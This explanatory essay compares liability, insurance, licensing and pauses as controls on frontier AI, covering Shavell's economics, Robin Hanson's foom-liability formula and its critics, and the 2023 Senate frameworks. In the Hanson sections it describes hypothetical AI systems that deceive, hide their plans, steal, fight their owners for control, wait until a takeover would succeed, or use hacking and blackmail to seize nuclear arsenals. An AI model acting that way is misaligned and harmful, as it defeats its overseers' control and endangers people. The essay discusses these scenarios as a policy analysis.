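# How AI safety advocates received proposals to use liability instead of licensing and pauses

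## Liability, insurance, licensing and pauses as ways to control a dangerous activity

Since 2023 several economists and legal scholars have proposed that the companies developing advanced AI should pay for the harm their systems cause, and carry insurance to cover it. They argue that this would control the technology better than government licences, detailed safety rules or a halt to development. In these liability-first proposals, payment for harm is the main control, and ex ante regulation (rules that apply before any harm occurs) has a minor part or none. The intended audience included many safety advocates, meaning the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, who had often pushed for regulation or outright bans instead. The debate that followed draws on law and economics much older than AI.

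### Tort law

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says it covers almost every civil wrong except breach of contract, including car accidents, punches, surgical mistakes and defective products. No legislature has to name an activity before tort law applies to it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone already owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger. This duty applies to the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

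The usual standard of liability is negligence, under which injurers pay only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. The owner of a pet tiger, for example, pays for injuries it causes even if the cage was well built. Courts reserve strict liability mostly for unusually dangerous activities, and the textbook cases are explosives and wild animals.

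Suppose an AI developer asks its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. Under negligence, the victims must show that the developer's containment was careless, while under strict liability they need only show that the developer's activity caused the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably treat frontier AI development as "abnormally dangerous", the legal category that triggers strict liability, but they note that courts rarely add activities to that category.

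A defendant who loses pays compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victim's loss. Sometimes the court adds punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish or deter. Weil told AXRP that American judges allow these only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. The Constitution also limits their size relative to the compensatory award.

### Why paying for harm should produce care

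Much of the economic theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard model. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The expected cost to society is then

*x* + *p(x)h*

and the best level of care, *x\**, is the one that makes this sum smallest. Beyond *x\**, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

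Under strict liability the firm pays for both its own care and the harm, so its private cost is the same sum and it chooses *x\** without anyone telling it what *x\** is. Negligence can produce the same level of care. If the court sets the required standard at *x\**, a firm that spends less is liable, and spending more brings it no further benefit. But the court then has to work out what *x\** is and find out what the firm actually did, which is hard when engineers disagree about the right precautions.

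The two standards also differ in how much of the activity they permit. A firm that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it does more of the dangerous activity than it would if it had to pay for them. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that may be hard to fit into a negligence standard. This gap is important for AI because building a more capable system is a decision about how much of the activity to do, and a court asking whether the builder was careful may never consider that decision.

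With liability insurance, the firm pays a premium and the insurer pays the damages. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and sets the premium at the expected damages, *p(x)h*, the firm again bears the full expected cost and again chooses *x\**. If the insurer cannot see this, taking more care does not lower the premium, so the firm has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers usually respond to it by covering only part of the loss.

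### Licences and pauses

Ex ante regulation can require tests, audits or safety standards. Licensing is a stronger form that forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Under licensing, an AI developer would need permission before training or releasing certain systems, even if no one had yet been harmed.

A pause halts the training or deployment of more capable AI systems for a set time or until certain conditions are met. It applies to careful and careless developers alike. Imposing it doesn't require estimating *h* or judging any one company's precautions. While the pause lasts, society goes without whatever good the delayed systems would have done.

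Liability could in principle lead a firm to pause voluntarily. Weil told AXRP that a company that thinks a release has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction should wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to inspect its models. But the company would base that choice on its own estimate of the danger.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability should be the main control on typical torts, while government should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. The four tests apply fairly easily to AI, though he was not writing about it.

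The distribution of knowledge about frontier AI tends to favour liability. Weil's main argument for liability is that the companies have most of the expertise, and a liability rule leaves them to find the right precautions. He also says that even the leading labs do not know how to build safe systems, which weakens the argument somewhat. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers firms that know their own circumstances but misjudge a danger common to all of them. If they underestimate the danger, they take too little care under liability, and a better-informed regulator can correct this. It is doubtful whether any government is better informed about AI than the companies.

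A large developer can pay for a defective product or a modest data breach, but not for a catastrophe with many thousands of deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages beyond a company's whole worth give it no further financial reason to be careful. The ability-to-pay test therefore strongly favours regulation for the harms that worry safety advocates most.

Liability also deters companies less when they might escape suit. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Where several companies built, adapted and sold the system, the victim also has to work out which of them caused the loss. Election interference may injure nobody in a way that a tort court recognises. Larger damages in the cases that do reach court can make up for some of these gaps, but not for kinds of harm for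 which nobody ever sues.

Liability has a modest advantage in administrative cost, because courts have work only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to watch all the time. Shavell made this point again in a 2012 paper on the enforcement costs of negligence and regulation. But by estimates Shavell cites, the liability system spends a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. There are also so few frontier developers to inspect that the savings from not having an inspector are probably small compared with the harms in question.

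The four tests split evenly between the two approaches, but they shouldn't be weighted equally. The ability to pay hardly matters for small harms and outweighs nearly everything else for very large ones.

### When the firm cannot pay

A judgment-proof defendant cannot pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of damages deters them too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts with an injurer who owns $30,000. A $100,000 judgment is no worse for this person than a $30,000 one, since either takes everything. The same logic applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant it should not and then spend too little on safety.

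In a hypothetical example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, an AI developer worth $100 billion can spend $5 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by two percentage points.

- Society gains 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion, for an outlay of $5 billion.
- The firm can lose no more than its $100 billion, so it saves at most 2% of that, or $2 billion.

The firm does not spend the money. It would have to be worth $250 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Strict liability with perfectly accurate courts does not help, because the shortfall comes from the firm's balance sheet. (The sum leaves out the fact that the $5 billion would itself reduce what the firm has left to lose. Shavell sets the same complication aside in his model.)

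Negligence does a little better. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 6% to 4%, and courts consider it part of reasonable care. A firm that skips it faces an expected loss of 6% of $100 billion, or $6 billion. A firm that spends the $5 billion escapes liability, even for the remaining 4% risk, so it takes the precaution. If the chance had started at 4%, the expected loss would have been only $4 billion and the firm would have skipped it. The incentive is stronger, as Shavell says, but it depends on a court knowing which precaution to demand.

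A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause has little reason to buy liability insurance. If a firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. A legislature can make the insurance compulsory, so that the firm's premium reflects the full expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. In the 1986 model, a fully insured firm takes no care if its insurer cannot monitor it.

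Insurers also limit how much they will cover, and Weil told AXRP that he understood policies to top out at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. Risks beyond some such point are uninsurable, meaning that the harm would be too large for any firm or insurer to pay for, or, in the extreme case of human extinction, that no court would survive to order payment.

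Shavell considers other remedies and finds a fault in each. They are minimum asset requirements for anyone who wants to carry on the activity, liability for parent companies and others with control over the injurer, criminal penalties, and direct safety regulation. Regulation can require the $5 billion precaution whatever the firm is worth, if the regulator knows to require it. But a firm that obeys the rules does not pay for the remaining expected harm, so it may still do too much of the activity.

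### Multiplying damages

A company that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may still avoid paying if victims don't trace their losses to it. Suppose its product causes four separate harms of $100 million each, but only one leads to a successful lawsuit because the other victims never identify the company as the cause. With ordinary damages, the company pays $100 million for $400 million of harm. If the successful plaintiff is awarded $400 million instead, the company pays for all the harm it caused.

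If an injurer has probability *q* of having to pay for a harm of size *h*, damages should equal *h*/*q*. When *q* is one in four, damages are four times the loss, with one part compensatory and three parts punitive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts ordinarily should award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, regardless of how wicked the conduct was. The legal threshold is malice or recklessness, so a court could refuse punitive damages in cases where the economists would award them.

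The multiplier soon runs into the judgment-proof problem. For a $50 billion harm with the same one in four chance of payment, the right award is $200 billion, which the firm worth $100 billion cannot pay. Two later proposals start from the idea of enlarged damages. One is the economist Robin Hanson's 2023 formula, and the other is Weil's scheme to charge developers, after a smaller harm, for the catastrophe they had risked.

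### Replacing rules or supporting them

Economists have long treated liability and regulation as partners as well as rivals. In his 1983 model Shavell puts both weaknesses of liability into one expression. If *y* is the firm's assets, the firm minimises

*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min{*h*, *y*}

where min{*h*, *y*} is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. For a $1 trillion harm, a firm worth $100 billion and a one in four chance of suit, the last two terms come to $25 billion. The firm takes care as if the harm were one-fortieth of its real size.

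The regulator in the model, by contrast, cannot tell which firms are more dangerous, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Combining liability with regulation generally works better than using either alone. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the minimum requires, so the regulator can set the minimum lower than it would without liability.

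That holds only while liability still influences what firms do. If firms are certain to be sued and can pay in full, liability alone gives the ideal result and regulation adds nothing. If *q* or *y* is low enough, no firm does more than the rules require, so liability has no further effect. Much of the later disagreement over AI is in effect about which of these conditions holds, and for which harms.

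Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that in some situations a firm that complies with safety standards should be free from lawsuits altogether. Their reason is that courts make mistakes, and unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity as well as harmful activity. Lawyers call such a protection a liability shield or safe harbor. Weil, by contrast, wants any AI safety statute to say that it leaves tort claims intact.

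He told AXRP that some specific requirements might improve safety somewhat, but that he would not want to rely entirely on a government's ability to write them. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law has an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and that anyone forced to choose between the two should probably choose regulation. The dispute is over whether liability can replace ex ante rules for frontier AI or only support them.

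## Robin Hanson's liability proposal of 2023 and the first replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the companies and outside experts to use the time to write safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The economist Joshua Gans, who quotes the letter in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), treats it as a call for ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs.

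Whether a halt was worthwhile depended on how dangerous the next model would be, and estimates varied widely. Jaan Tallinn, who explained the reasoning behind the letter on a podcast that April, thought each new large model had between a 1% and a 50% chance of killing everyone, with 7% as his best guess. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news and also worries about extinction, reported Tallinn's estimate in *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things* (2023), but thought the risk from training GPT-4 had been close to zero. The economist Tyler Cowen opposed the pause outright in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), predicting that it would politicise AI development, damage national security and accomplish very little, and that politicians might extend it indefinitely.

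### A compromise over foom

The economist Robin Hanson offered a compromise in April 2023 in *Foom Liability*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was less worried than some about extreme near-term scenarios, but he wanted a rule that would do a lot of good if the danger was real and little harm if it was not, so that policy wouldn't depend on his or anyone else's estimate of the risk.

Hanson had in mind the danger of foom, in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its makers lose control before they notice. In his version, someone sets an AI system to improve itself, and it finds a huge, secret improvement that works across many kinds of task and keeps producing gains. The system becomes an agent, meaning it acts in the world to achieve goals, and those goals change radically as it grows. Its owners either notice nothing worrying or fail to act until the system can hide its plans or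 escape their control. It then keeps growing and kills everyone.

Hanson expected many partial versions of this story for every complete one, because so much has to go wrong together in the complete version. An AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or it might escape its owners' control but lack the range of abilities needed to do existential damage. These are near misses, incidents that do limited harm but could have led to a catastrophe. Hanson argued that if the owners of AI systems had to pay for near misses, and pay more the closer the miss, they would take precautions that also made the worst case less likely.

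Hanson's proposal works only if the precautions that prevent smaller harms also help prevent an AI takeover. Monitoring its systems closely to avoid a $10 million theft also makes a company more likely to catch an attempted takeover, but keeping those systems away from bank accounts may not.

Hanson wanted strict liability because courts would struggle to judge how much care against foom is enough. He compared foom to dynamite and pet tigers, which he described as unfamiliar activities. To address the judgment-proof problem, he proposed requiring companies at substantial risk of liability to carry insurance or otherwise prove that they could pay.

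One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias objected that unfamiliarity alone is not enough for strict liability, because otherwise the first building made with prestressed concrete would have qualified. The reader is right about the law, and this is a problem for Hanson's compromise. A court or legislature would have to decide that AI is unusually dangerous before singling it out for strict liability, and Hanson had hoped to leave that question open.

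### The formula

Hanson proposed this rule for the damages owed:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero and *F* is a number greater than one, and policymakers would choose both. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to causing the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
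- it deceived someone intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Hanson gave no values for *M* and *F*, so this example uses $1 million for *M* and 2 for *F*. Suppose an AI agent that does many kinds of work for a company steals from a supplier and lies about it in its reports, causing $10 million of harm. Agency, wide scope, deception and theft all contributed, so *N* is 4 and the company owes $11 million × 16, or $176 million. If all eight conditions had contributed, it would owe $11 million × 256, or about $2.8 billion.

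These results depend heavily on *F*. For the same $10 million harm, and with *M* still at $1 million, other values of *F* give the following:

| *F* | Damages when *N* = 4 | Damages when *N* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $56 million | $282 million |
| 2 | $176 million | $2.8 billion |
| 3 | $891 million | $72 billion |
| 4 | $2.8 billion | $721 billion |

When *N* is 8, raising *F* by 1% raises the damages by about 8%, while raising *H* by 1% raises them by slightly less than 1%. Once *F* exceeds roughly 2.3, the worst-case damages exceed $10 billion, which Weil understood to be the upper limit of liability policies. Hanson thought that people who agreed on the general approach could then just argue over the values of *M* and *F*. But someone who fears foom will want a much larger *F* than someone who doesn't, so choosing *F* reopens the dispute over risk that he hoped to avoid.

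The theory of punitive damages offers one way to choose *F*. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a multiplier of 256 suits a case in which only one harm in 256 leads to payment. Extinction never leads to payment, so damages for near misses would have to cover its whole cost. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, or about 28 million near misses at $2.8 billion each. With *F* at 2, the formula probably charges companies for only a tiny part of the extinction risk they create, if they create any.

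*M* matters mainly when the harm is small. If an AI system breaks into a small firm's server and the firm spends $10,000 cleaning up, five conditions and an *F* of 2 would make the damages $320,000 without *M* and about $32 million with *M* at $1 million. Another reader asked how *M* could be anything but zero, since a positive *M* seems to mean that everyone owes damages before doing anything. Hanson's definition of a near miss, which he gave in the same discussion, requires that someone hurt another person whom they had a duty not to hurt, that an AI system was involved, and that at least one of the eight factors was present. The owner of an AI system that is stopped before it hurts anyone therefore owes nothing.

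The same reader saw a harder problem in the exponent. Lawyers for the company would argue that one large incident was several small ones. If they persuaded the court that the $176 million case was two separate incidents, each with $5 million of harm and two conditions, the company would owe $24 million for each, or $48 million in all. The victims' lawyers would argue for a single incident, and Hanson's post has no rule for deciding where one incident ends and the next begins.

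In June 2024 Hanson added that most of the extra damages should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims. Otherwise, someone who lost $10 million could collect $2.8 billion and would have reason to hope for an accident.

### Whether near misses would come first

A reader on Overcoming Bias also predicted that the people Hanson was trying to win over would see no use in the proposal. The reader argued that those who fear foom do so because they don't expect near misses. They think an AI system clever enough to take over would know that waiting improves its chances. If its abilities were growing fast, a brief wait might raise its chance of success from 50% to 99.99%. The reader did not find this view of AI convincing.

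Hanson replied with a link to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of the foom scenario, who had written: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." This was a real concession from someone Hanson called the "top foom doomer", but it was only one sentence, and it depended on worldwide enforcement, a very demanding condition. Yudkowsky did not say that liability could replace a halt. He also did not explain why an AI system would reveal its intentions early, so the reader's argument still stood.

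Others worried that liability would hinder innovation. Hanson answered that if near misses were rare, lawsuits would be rare too, and the effect on the industry would be modest. This fits his aim of a policy that burdens companies little when the danger is small. But near misses could also be rare because capable systems wait until they can win. Companies would then pay almost nothing and have little extra reason for care, even though the danger was great. Hanson's policy makes sense for people who disagree about how likely foom is, but only if they agree that smaller accidents would come first.

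One reader doubted that many incidents would cause harm a company could pay for, because either someone would stop the AI system before it hurt anyone, or the harm would be so large that the company would go bankrupt whatever the formula. Thefts and break-ins do fall between these extremes, and Hanson's list of conditions fits them fairly well.

Another reader pointed out that a company that caught its own system trying to escape would have a strong reason to hide it. Hanson replied that companies would still try to prevent near misses that nobody would detect, because they could not prevent the detectable ones otherwise. Even if he is right, that gives a company no reason to report an incident after it happens. Readers suggested rewarding insiders who leak news of such incidents.

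One counter-proposal resembled a bet on policy. People who think the risk is high and people who think it is low would agree now on events that would trigger tighter restrictions. The second group could accept this because they expect the events never to happen. As in Hanson's scheme, the burden would depend on what AI systems turn out to do, but it would take the form of more regulation, which, unlike liability, does not require a victim or a defendant who can pay damages.

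### Peter McCluskey's forecast

Peter McCluskey wrote the longest early reply, his own *Foom Liability*, which he published on his blog Bayesian Investor in June 2023 and also posted to LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write. He at first saw foom liability as a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. After more thought, he came to prefer it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban.

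McCluskey wanted the most ambitious AI companies worldwide to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He argued that whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians, bureaucrats or industry committees. He also thought established companies were less likely to exploit liability than regulation, and that liability was less likely to stifle a good technology for ever.

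McCluskey guessed that liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, because some accidents would do more damage than any company could pay for. This bothered him less than one might expect, because he wasn't very worried that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would train a system it believed had a 5% chance of killing everyone. His main worry was a less responsible company that was overconfident about safety. Where McCluskey saw a 5% chance of extinction, that company's insurer might see a 5% chance of a minor war, and the premium for the war might be enough to make the company change course.

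That is a better argument for compulsory insurance than the usual one about ability to pay, because an insurer would give a second opinion on the risk before a confident developer began a dangerous training run. But it depends on the insurer knowing something the developer has overlooked.

The size of the penalty was harder to settle. McCluskey imagined an AI system that uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals. People then shut it down without clear harm to anyone innocent. He thought the penalty should be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Under Hanson's formula, nearly all of that would have to come from *M*. With *M* at $1 million and all eight conditions present, *F* would have to be about 3.2, or between about 2.4 and 4.2 for McCluskey's full range.

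He then gave rough probabilities for what would happen if countries agreed to require strict liability for foom-like accidents:

| Outcome | Probability | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to cover the research, and governments enforce the requirement strictly |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Large companies postpone risky training, while some start-ups avoid the requirement |
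| "Goldilocks" | 10% | AGI comes a year or two later, and companies do more safety research |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can buy the insurance |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies carry on whatever the insurance costs |

McCluskey gave the leaky ban a probability of more than half because it would be hard to define which research needs insurance. Uber and Airbnb grew by competing with taxis and hotels without meeting the formal definition of either, and he expected clever start-ups to do the same with AI. He thought safety researchers might gain one to five years, but more reckless developers might then build AGI, and he could not tell whether the net effect would be good.

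In the outcome he hoped for, insurers would at first ask more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable companies. A year later one would sell a policy for $5 billion, and six months after that several would sell them for $3 billion. The price would presumably fall because systems had become safer or insurers understood the risk better. In the oligopoly case, insurers would learn too little to offer useful ideas about safety, and the premium would mostly serve as a fee for entering the market.

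McCluskey put the chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, which he said was a guess, and called that a great deal given how precarious he thought the situation was. His support for liability over a pause rested on low expectations of both. He judged the insurance requirement only slightly harder to implement than a pause or ban. International agreement would also be difficult, because some countries might let fly-by-night insurers sell policies that would never pay out.

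### Suing after extinction

One LessWrong commenter thought that relying on liability meant confusing harms with risks. Liability applies to harms, the commenter wrote, and nobody could bring a claim for extinction because everyone with the legal right to sue would be dead. Claims for lesser harms were possible in principle, but the commenter had not seen anyone describe a specific one.

A second commenter replied that Hanson had dealt with this, since his scheme applied to harms short of extinction. It was meant to push companies away from the conditions that lead to harm, many of which are the same for small and large harms. For example, a company that lets its AI systems send emails without limits or monitoring makes both automated phishing scams and an AI-engineered pandemic easier. Victims of the scams can sue, and under Hanson's formula the negligent monitoring would raise the damages.

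The first commenter asked for an example of another field where near misses create liability, and could think only of tobacco and environmental rules, where legislatures had used fines instead. They wrote that it would be simpler for government to prevent the risky behaviour directly. The defender agreed that this would be better if governments could do it, and clarified that the scheme required actual harm.

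This partly persuaded the sceptic, who reread the proposal, took it to mean extra liability for harms that AI systems had actually caused, and said their reaction against it was now much weaker. They already accepted a mix of punitive and compensatory damages for many kinds of claim. Much of the disagreement had come from the term "near miss", which ordinarily means that nobody was hurt.

The objection still applies to any catastrophe that is not preceded by a smaller harm for which victims could be compensated. Weil later based his own answer on the same idea as Hanson's. In a commentary for LawAI, he argued that courts should add punitive damages in near-miss cases because no court could issue a judgment after the catastrophe itself.

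Another commenter distrusted the proposal because it came from Hanson. The commenter wrote that Hanson wanted AI to replace humans, and that readers should assume anything he argued about AI was meant to bring that about sooner. Mowshowitz had also criticised Hanson's politics in April. He agreed with Hanson about regulation in almost every other field, but thought the real "doomers" were people like Hanson, who feared that ordinary laws and public caution would destroy most of the future's value. Hanson's motives have little bearing on what the formula would do. With *F* at 4, one bad incident could bankrupt nearly any company, so the proposal seems unlikely to speed up AI.

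### Economists on ordinary harms

Cowen objected to developer liability as well as to the pause. In *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?* (2023) he argued that the law should place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If criminals plan a bank robbery by email, nobody holds the email provider responsible, because it has no control over the robbery. But a zoo that leaves the lion's cage unlocked is responsible, because it could easily have locked it. Cowen thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were mostly like email, or like books and maps that criminals find useful. He added that full liability for everything these models write would probably bankrupt the companies, and that anyone who wanted that result should say so.

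He allowed that partial or joint liability might make sense if a simple fix would stop a model from producing some kinds of harmful information. In *AI and economic liability* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he added that he was not claiming that zero corporate liability is always correct.

Cowen and Hanson were talking about different kinds of accidents. Cowen's examples are people misusing a tool or believing bad advice, and in most of them the user could have avoided the harm. Hanson's proposal increases damages when the AI system itself deceives people, steals or resists its owners. In those cases there may be no human criminal to blame, and the company that runs the system could probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost, so it resembles the zoo by Cowen's own test.

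Safety advocates also continued to disagree about liability for misuse. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (December 2023), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth answered readers who thought manufacturers should not have to make cars or knives robust to misuse. A critic in the comments asked whether his policy meant that the September 11 attacks should have bankrupted Boeing. Someone replied that about 3,000 deaths, valued at a typical life insurance payout, came to roughly half a billion dollars, while Boeing was worth about $150 billion. The total depends heavily on the value assigned to each death, but even at $10 million each it would be $30 billion, which Boeing could perhaps still survive.

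Gans opposed delay for a different reason. In his model, society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 5 in each. Using it for one period has an expected value of −0.5. But society can then stop if AI proves harmful, or gain another 1 in the second period if it proves harmless. Discounted by a tenth, that second-period gain has an expected value of 0.63, which outweighs the expected first-period loss, so society does better by using AI and finding out.

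This holds only if society can stop using AI. If it must continue whatever it learns, the same figures give an expected loss of 0.95. Gans associated catastrophic risk with a future AGI and was thinking mainly of misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks. He wanted governments to be ready to respond to these harms after they occurred, but he did not propose making developers pay for them. He mentioned liability as a warning, citing research by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. McCluskey had made a similar point about small aircraft, blaming liability rules for holding back innovation. Both examples are evidence against the idea that liability necessarily hinders a technology less than regulation does.

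By August 2026, Mowshowitz had come to favour liability over laws that dictate how companies train their models. In an interview that month, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he argued that governments are slow to undo a bad requirement and that companies might get round a ban with something worse. He said a developer should be strictly liable, perhaps even criminally, if its AI system does what would be a crime for a human acting with intent. "I'm not telling you how to do it," he explained. But he also wanted to limit the pace of development directly, by restricting training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models.

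## Liability beside licensing in the 2023 Senate frameworks

While Hanson's readers argued over whether liability could replace a pause, the US Senate faced the more basic problem that a 1996 internet law might already protect AI companies from many of the lawsuits a liability scheme needs. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican of Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat of Connecticut) tried to remove that protection. In September they also proposed licensing AI developers.

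### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that takes material down in good faith. If a diner posts a false and damaging review, the restaurant's owner can sue the diner but generally not the review site.

This rule is hard to apply to chatbots. Suppose a user asks one about a local teacher and it invents a criminal conviction. The company could argue that the answer depended on the user's prompt, so the information came partly from someone else. The teacher would reply that the company's own system wrote the false sentence. The company would have a better case if the chatbot had copied the sentence from a newspaper's website, because the chatbot would then have acted more like a search engine. The Future of Life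 Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) describes a similar spectrum, from search engine to creative engine, as the prevailing academic view. As of mid-2024, the courts had not settled the question.

Some legal experts thought Section 230 covered generative AI, according to Axios' *First look*, an article on the senators' bill. They feared that without that protection developers would face ruinous lawsuits or make their products too cautious to be useful. Others expected courts to treat a system like ChatGPT as the provider of its own content, which would leave its developer unprotected.

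The law matters less for some of the harms that worry safety advocates. A company might invoke it if its model gave someone instructions for a weapon, since instructions are information. It probably wouldn't help a company much if its AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down. Removing the protection would therefore let some additional victims sue, but the judgment-proof problem would remain.

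### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced *S. 1993* in the U.S. Senate on 14 June 2023. The bill would add an exception to Section 230 for any civil claim or criminal charge where the conduct at issue involves an online service's use or provision of generative AI. It would keep the protection for good-faith removal of material.

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), an announcement from Senator Hawley's office, the sponsors promised to empower Americans to sue AI companies. But the bill would only remove a defence. A teacher suing for defamation would still have to prove it under state law, and someone injured by a chatbot's medical advice would usually have to prove negligence or a defect in the product. The bill did not set a standard of care, require insurance or increase damages. Blumenthal called it a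 "first step" towards rules for AI.

The sponsors had some reason to think the industry would not resist. At a hearing in May, all three witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had agreed that Congress needed to act. Blumenthal later recalled that panelists at two early hearings had said Section 230 should not apply to AI. Hawley said every company witness he asked had denied being covered by it.

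The companies gave up little with these answers. A company can tell a Senate committee that it doesn't think it has immunity and still claim immunity when someone sues. It can also accept ordinary negligence suits while opposing strict liability. Axios found it hard to imagine Microsoft and OpenAI accepting the bill, even though Altman had welcomed regulation.

### A licence and a right to sue

By July, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a new AI agency. He listed measures he thought both parties could support in that month's hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). They included licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, and testing and audits by independent experts or, preferably, the new agency. Hawley concentrated on access to the courts, saying that rights on paper were worth nothing if Americans could not enforce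 them there.

The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Blumenthal said their written testimony reinforced public fears about AI, potentially including human extinction. Amodei's opening remarks focused on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could supply some of the knowledge an attacker would lack, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would supply all of it within two or three years.

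He recommended a testing and auditing regime for new models, which he compared to cars and aeroplanes. He also recommended tighter security for the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models themselves. Ordinary liability would do little about the danger he described, because the attacker would not care about damages and the developer could be unable to pay them.

The senators announced their framework on 8 September. According to *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and seek a licence. Applicants would submit information about their models and how they managed the risks, and the body could audit them. The framework also called for export controls, public information about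 AI systems and protections for consumers and children.

On liability, Congress would, under the framework, let both the oversight body and private citizens take action when AI systems "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms". Cognizable harms are those a court will recognise. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI.

The framework used liability in addition to licensing. If a developer wanted to release a model that might help people attack hospital computers, the oversight body could demand tests or refuse the licence. If it granted the licence and an attack still happened, injured patients could try to sue the developer. The framework did not shield licensed companies from liability.

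The licensing system would also have made some lawsuits easier. The oversight body was to run a public database of AI systems that included serious incidents and failures that caused harm. A patient who would otherwise never learn that AI played a part in the attack might find out from it, and might also learn whose model it was. Fewer of those who caused harm would avoid being sued. The power to refuse a licence would also help with harms too large for a developer to pay for.

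The senators left the most contested details open. They did not choose between negligence and strict liability, require insurance, or explain how a court should divide responsibility between the company that built a model and another that adapted it. These details make up most of a proposal like Hanson's, but the senators meant to control much of the risk through licensing.

At a hearing on 12 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "strong and positive". William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, agreed that companies should not release frontier models before they were safe, but dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog worried about half-measures, including audits and certifications. He said lawmakers who went straight to guardrails failed to ask whether some AI systems should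 exist at all. That is a fair criticism of a licensing body that only checks paperwork, and it applies at least as strongly to liability, which lets the company decide whether to build a system.

### What safety groups asked for

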